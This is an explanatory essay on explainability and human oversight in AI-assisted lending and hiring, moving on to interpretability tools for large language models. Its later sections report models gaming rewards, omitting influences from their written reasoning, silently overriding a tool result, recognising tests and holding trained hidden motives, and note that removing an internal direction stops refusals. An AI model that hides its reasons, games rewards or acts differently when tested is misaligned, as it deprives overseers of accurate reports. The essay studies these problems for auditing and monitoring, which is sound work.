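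Everyone who got advice also saw the grades, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. But a visible minus sign next to "female", together with a warning, was not enough to make professionals resist the advice. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for more than human checks.

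Public scandals may make reviewers more careful. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested for "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more when it matches stereotypes about a group. It did not find this tendency among 1,345 civil servants studied shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but an experiment run only after the scandal cannot confirm this.

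### Nine legal experts and a refused loan

Most of these experiments tested people who use AI advice. State and colleagues instead consulted specialists in European data-protection law to see whether standard explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

Each expert played the role of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank had refused credit to a customer because a complex model, which was right in about 82% of cases, had rated the customer as high-risk. Each expert received general information about the model and its accuracy, then saw a global explanation and two of three local explanations.

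| Explanation | What it contained | Experts who saw it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | A chart of how much each feature mattered across the whole model | 9 | Nothing about this customer, and too little to contest the refusal |
| Local SHAP | Two charts of each feature's contribution to this decision | 8 | Somewhat useful, but confusing to look at |
| DiCE, a program that finds counterfactuals | A table with two altered files that would have led to approval | 6 | Clearer about which facts mattered, though the method itself puzzled some |
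| LORE, a program that finds rules | One rule that fitted the refusal and one that would have led to approval | 4 | Anything from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the rest |

Each expert went through these explanations for two customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. Their answers hardly changed between the two. One expert wanted the same information in both cases because what mattered was how the model worked.

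The experts had trouble with the charts in particular. One would have needed extra training to interpret the global chart. Another suspected that it was misleading, because a reader might conclude that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would improve the chance of approval. Bilodeau's theorem gives reason to distrust this kind of inference. An expert who saw the rules called them "too difficult for a random bank consumer". In the interviews, one participant found the pictures unclear, and others said they struggled even though they were lawyers or had read some of the research.

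Some experts also wanted to know what data the model had been trained on, or how much each fact about the customer had counted. The rules did not make clear what would happen if other circumstances changed as well. In two interviews, experts argued strongly that an account of how the model reached its result should be accompanied by a justification, meaning the reasons why the bank is allowed to decide this way. Górski also calls for this. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the refusal, but the experts generally did not think that the counterfactuals or the SHAP charts would let a customer check whether the refusal was lawful and fair. They suggested adding plain text to the charts, and one proposed layered explanations, with a short answer first and more detail for readers who want it.

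Nine experts are too few to establish how common these views are. Even if State and colleagues had picked them at random, agreement among six would be compatible with a true share from about 30% to 93%. They found participants through their own professional contacts, and most were academics. The researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading and that their own judgement influenced how they sorted the answers. They also asked the experts to assume that the bank was telling the truth, which removes the main problem in a real dispute.

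The study's main limitation is that the experts rated their own understanding. Nobody tested whether they could predict the model's next decision, and their opinions about the average customer were guesses. The study is better evidence that a problem exists than of its size. Still, if specialists find a standard SHAP chart confusing, a bank shouldn't assume that its customers will understand one.

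### Feeling fairly treated

The people affected by a decision may judge its fairness partly by how much they learn about it. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) reports an online study in which people viewed an automated system more favourably the more information they received about it, all else being equal. Schöffer warns that a dishonest company could exploit this to win vulnerable people's trust in a bad system.

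In another of Schöffer's studies, people could override an AI's recommendations, and they did so differently depending on whether the explanation showed that the AI used sensitive information such as gender. The two patterns of overriding had opposite effects on the fairness of the final decisions. An explanation that shows no use of sensitive information can therefore affect fairness as much as one that does.

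These studies recorded opinions and choices in experiments. They did not track how many real applicants used an explanation to appeal, and solid figures on this are hard to find. A bank could produce them by sending different letters to randomly chosen groups, but it would need to count how many appeals came from people it had wrongly refused, as well as the total. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. With one letter, 10% of each group appeals, giving 100 appeals, 10 of them from the wrongly refused. With a clearer letter, 5% of the correctly refused and 40% of the wrongly refused appeal, giving 45 and 40 appeals, or 85 in total. The clearer letter leads to fewer appeals overall but four times as many from people the bank should have approved.

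### Designs that make people think

Some designs do help people catch errors. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before they knew there would be a model. They then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box had about the same influence. But people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistakes better than such participants had in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments.

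In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting its errors, but this disadvantage essentially disappeared among those who saw the note. A bank could do something similar by flagging applications unlike those in its training data, or by asking officers for their own assessment before they see the score, though the second option would take more of the officers' time.

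Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance *cognitive forcing*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites one study that found such designs can reduce overreliance and another that reduced it by showing people only part of the explanation. According to *AI Knows Best?*, people are also more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations contradict each other.

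Explanations are also more useful when readers can check them against something they know. One of State's experts pointed out that a counterfactual lets customers check whether the bank entered their data correctly. The freelance translator could do this, but a loan officer with only the coded file could not. Human review can work when reviewers have such knowledge. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

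Financial regulators have become more doubtful about relying on such reviewers. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned keeping a person in the process as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. But a bank that is accountable for its decisions still has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

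The German research institute ZEW (2023) proposed that the AI Act require tests of whether human oversight works, and that nobody rely on oversight where it fails. A bank could test this by mixing applications with known errors into its loan officers' normal work, along with the documents that reveal the errors, and counting how many errors the officers correct.

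## Can the workings of large language models be read?

Employers use large language models (LLMs) to screen CVs, and a public agency could use one to draft benefit decisions. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its AI screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

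The methods that explain a credit score work less well on a model that reads free text. LIME and SHAP switch features on and off, but a CV has no fixed list of features. If every word of a 400-word CV counts as a feature, there are more than 10¹²⁰ combinations, and most are broken sentences. SHAP also needs a reference input for comparison, and nobody can say what a neutral CV looks like. Size is another obstacle, since Wachter and colleagues' law school network had 941 weights, while Mistral Small 24B, a fairly small LLM, has about 24 billion. Fairness metrics still work, but they don't show what caused a gap between groups.

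An LLM can also write its own account of a decision. If one had refused the freelance translator's loan, it could have written a polite, well-argued letter of explanation in seconds. This would be the easiest way to get an explanation, if the letter were an accurate account of how the model reached its decision.

### The account a model writes of itself

Many LLMs write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning models* are LLMs trained to do this at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer.

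They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, including an expert's suggested answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then looked at the questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and calculated

faithfulness = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

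When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. One hint claimed that the user had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which an overseer would particularly want to know about. Claude's reasoning mentioned that hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek's 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

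In a second experiment, the team trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six tasks, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model's reasoning may mention the hint only in a final check, after other considerations have settled the answer, in which case searching the text for the hint would give the wrong result. These are fair objections to using the score as a measure of honesty, although the paper's experiments used only small models. They apply less to a refusal letter. If an applicant's name tipped the decision and the letter lists only five other considerations, it misleads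 the applicant, even if all five played a part.

Results also depend on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test with only harmful hints would have made its reasoning seem almost completely candid. An earlier study found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people.

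Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that a monitor can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who relies on written reasoning could therefore learn less from each new generation.

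### Concepts as directions

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network from its internal activity. An LLM splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a *vector*, a list of thousands of numbers called *activations*. Anyone who has the model can easily record these numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

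Many concepts correspond to a direction in this space of numbers. To find one, a researcher runs two sets of texts through the model, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 5) for CVs with men's names and (2, 1) for CVs with women's names. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

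To read any other CV along this direction, a program multiplies each number in the CV's activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A CV with the activation (9, 2) gets 9 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7. The men's average also gets 7 and the women's gets 2, so the program would guess that this CV has a man's name.

The reading shows that the model holds the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. They can add the direction to push the activation towards one concept, subtract the activation's component along that direction, or set the component to a chosen value. Researchers have stopped models from refusing harmful requests by subtracting such a component. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has a causal role. The test doesn't explain the rest of the activation,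 or how the model came to use that direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

The researcher in this example had to decide in advance to look for gender. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the amount of that direction, which is zero for most of them. (Confusingly, researchers call these directions "features", although they are not inputs to the model.) A common version of the training program minimises

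(squared distance between h and its reconstruction) + λ · (sum of all the amounts)

Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. The amounts add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the program chooses the second. Choosing the smaller sum usually makes the result easier to read, but the shorter description isn't necessarily the one that matches the model's computation.

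Someone must then work out what each direction means, usually from the texts in which it is most active, and test that interpretation by turning the direction up or down. In 2024, Anthropic turned up a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Sparse autoencoders lose much of a language model's activity when they reconstruct it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million directions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

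In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. A *linear probe*, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been fitted to. Detectors built from the autoencoder's directions did worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

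This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders where the auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, as with gender, but weaker evidence against using them for their original purpose of discovering the unexpected. Even when used for discovery, they can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover, so an auditor who finds no direction for ethnicity can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

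### Tracing the path to one answer

An *attribution graph* is a diagram used to explain a single answer. It links such directions into a path from the question to the answer. To build it, a program records which directions were active as the model processed the text, estimates how strongly each one affected later ones and the answer, and removes the weak links.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. But they reported that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

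*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more recent example that is closer to administrative work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced its final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

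Opus happened to be right. In a benefits office, however, the tool might be the official calculator for a claimant's income, and a caseworker who read only the model's output would assume the figure came from the calculator. A log of the tool's results would reveal the mismatch without any interpretability research, but the graph also shows the likely cause.

### Turning activity into text

A graph or a list of directions still needs an expert to interpret it. Several newer methods produce words instead. *LatentQA* trains one model to answer open questions about another's activations, but the training requires examples for which researchers already have answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder* avoids this requirement. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

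1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a short text about it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to recreate the activation.

Training rewards texts that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3, the share of variance explained is 0.7. The team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remainder may still matter, because a bias that changes one hiring decision in ten may depend on a very small part of the activation.

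This measure does not require the text to be true, so the team tested the text by intervening on the model. Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was preparing to end the second line with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to Opus's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

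In a second test, the user asked Opus for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something that influenced the choice.

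The most useful result for an auditor concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts repeatedly described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian, even before anything in the conversation plausibly suggested it. This led developers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Here an interpretability tool helped developers trace an error to a cause they could fix, as its advocates had hoped. The example also matters for discrimination law, because a hiring model that guessed applicants' first languages in this way could treat them differently by national origin.

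The texts also contain many false statements. Some quote sentences that never appeared in the input. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so they look for confirmation by other methods.

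Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens of text for every activation it describes.

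The verbalizer's texts have already revealed a problem for audits that rely on queries. They contained signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Claude rarely mentioned this in its written reasoning. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect an emissions test, but an LLM may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. A hiring model that passes an audit with obviously artificial CVs might behave differently with real ones.

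### Hiring bias that appeared with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an internal edit to correct discrimination directly. Earlier studies had given LLMs pairs of CVs that differed only in names suggesting race or gender, and a simple instruction not to discriminate had removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks repeated these tests with real CVs from the IT sector and added details that an employer would probably include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

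They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. The table gives the gap in interview rates between the Black and white versions of the same CVs.

| Test, with instructions against bias | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple test, four open models | About 2 percentage points or less |
| Details about Meta added, Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
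| Details about Meta added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answering only yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| The same details, with written reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Written reasoning, plus the instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |
| Realistic details, with the internal edit, open models | Typically under 1 point, always below 2.5 |

A gap of 11 points would mean, for example, that 40 of 100 CVs got an interview with white-associated names and 51 of the same CVs got one with Black-associated names. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they removed that language.

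No instruction reliably solved the problem, and asking for written reasoning helped in one setting but not in another. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for an explanation may even make bias worse.

The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In every case, the model's reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the decision and mentioned neither characteristic. With a sample of 63, the true rate of such mentions could still be as high as about 5%, but an inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have missed almost all of the discrimination.

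### Removing race and gender from the calculation

The internal edit uses directions like the one in the earlier example. Karvonen and Marks calculated one for race and one for gender from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios, after scaling each number in the activations by how much it normally varies. For each direction, they found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average readings. While the model processed a CV, they then changed every activation, v, to

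v′ = v − (reading of v along u − b) · u

In the two-number example, the men's average reading is 7 and the women's is 2, so b is 4.5. Suppose one CV has the activation (9, 2) with a man's name and (6, −2) with a woman's, which also give readings of 7 and 2. The edit subtracts 2.5 · (0.6, 0.8) from the first activation and adds it to the second, so both become (7.5, 0). If the rest of the model's activity is also the same for both versions of the CV, the model must make the same decision about them.

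Subtracting the whole component would also make the two versions equal, but it would set both readings to 0, which is below both groups' averages. The model might rarely encounter such an activation in normal use. When Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler edit, it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, some of which could no longer give valid answers. Moving every reading to the midpoint did much less harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. Gemma-3 12B, the worst affected, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

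The edit also worked when the CVs indicated race indirectly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to indicate Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate white ones. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit reduced the gap. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, but the directions came from texts unrelated to colleges, so the models were probably responding to race.

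This is the clearest case of interpretability and fairness correction working as one tool. Unlike separate thresholds for each group, it doesn't require the employer to know an applicant's race or gender. It also doesn't depend on which group the model favours, which matters because the direction of bias varies. "Can LLMs Hire Fairly?" tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction had reversed between generations of models. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on anonymised Singaporean CVs and found that they favoured CVs with signs that the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man.

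### How far the hiring result reaches

The experiment measures whether a model treats two versions of one CV alike, not whether real applicants from different groups get equal results. *PopResume* (2026) objects that inserting a name or a college into a CV breaks its natural connection with the rest of the CV. Real groups may also differ in schooling, work history or gaps in employment, so a model that passed the paired test could still select far fewer people from one group. New York City's impact ratio, which uses actual selection rates, might then be as bad as before.

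People also have to specify a characteristic before they can remove it. Karvonen and Marks studied two races and two genders, but not age, disability or combinations such as Black women. The CVs in Tan and colleagues' study contained no names, but the models still inferred ethnicity and gender from languages, hobbies and volunteering. A direction calculated from American names might not capture those signals.

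The tests also did not establish whether the edited models chose good candidates. The edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points where there had been little bias, which suggests that it left most decisions unchanged. But MMLU does not measure skill at hiring, and the tests generally did not include a detailed job description. Rejected candidates could not learn from the edit why they were rejected, or why a company's description produced a bias.

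The method also requires access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, because the companies behind GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini do not give customers that access. An employer that rents one of those models can use the paired tests to find the bias, but would have to ask the supplier to correct it.

### From full explanation to working monitors

Two of the leading research teams have given up complete explanation of models as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, where it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence on the decision was Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises when it is being tested.

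Anthropic's team followed with its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. For years it had mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey explains that it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a network has proved difficult. Translating its activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the team changed direction partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less valuable and the need to investigate why models misbehave is growing.

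Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanation. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are easier to interpret than most people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of LLM, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons also seemed to have a single function, and automatically written descriptions predicted when they would be active. The post praises this work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Small average errors are also less reassuring in discrimination cases, where the disputed effect may be small and confined to a few applicants.

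The tools are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In results they present as preliminary, it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version.

No regulator appears to have accepted a reading of a model's internal activity as proof that a decision system is lawful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body without a regulator's powers, is cautious about monitoring in general. It describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as "poorly understood" and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Banks are still interested. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is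 an interview with two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank could use such a monitor to decide which cases its staff should check. To satisfy a supervisor, it would also need to know how often the monitor misses a bad decision, which it could measure on cases with known faults.
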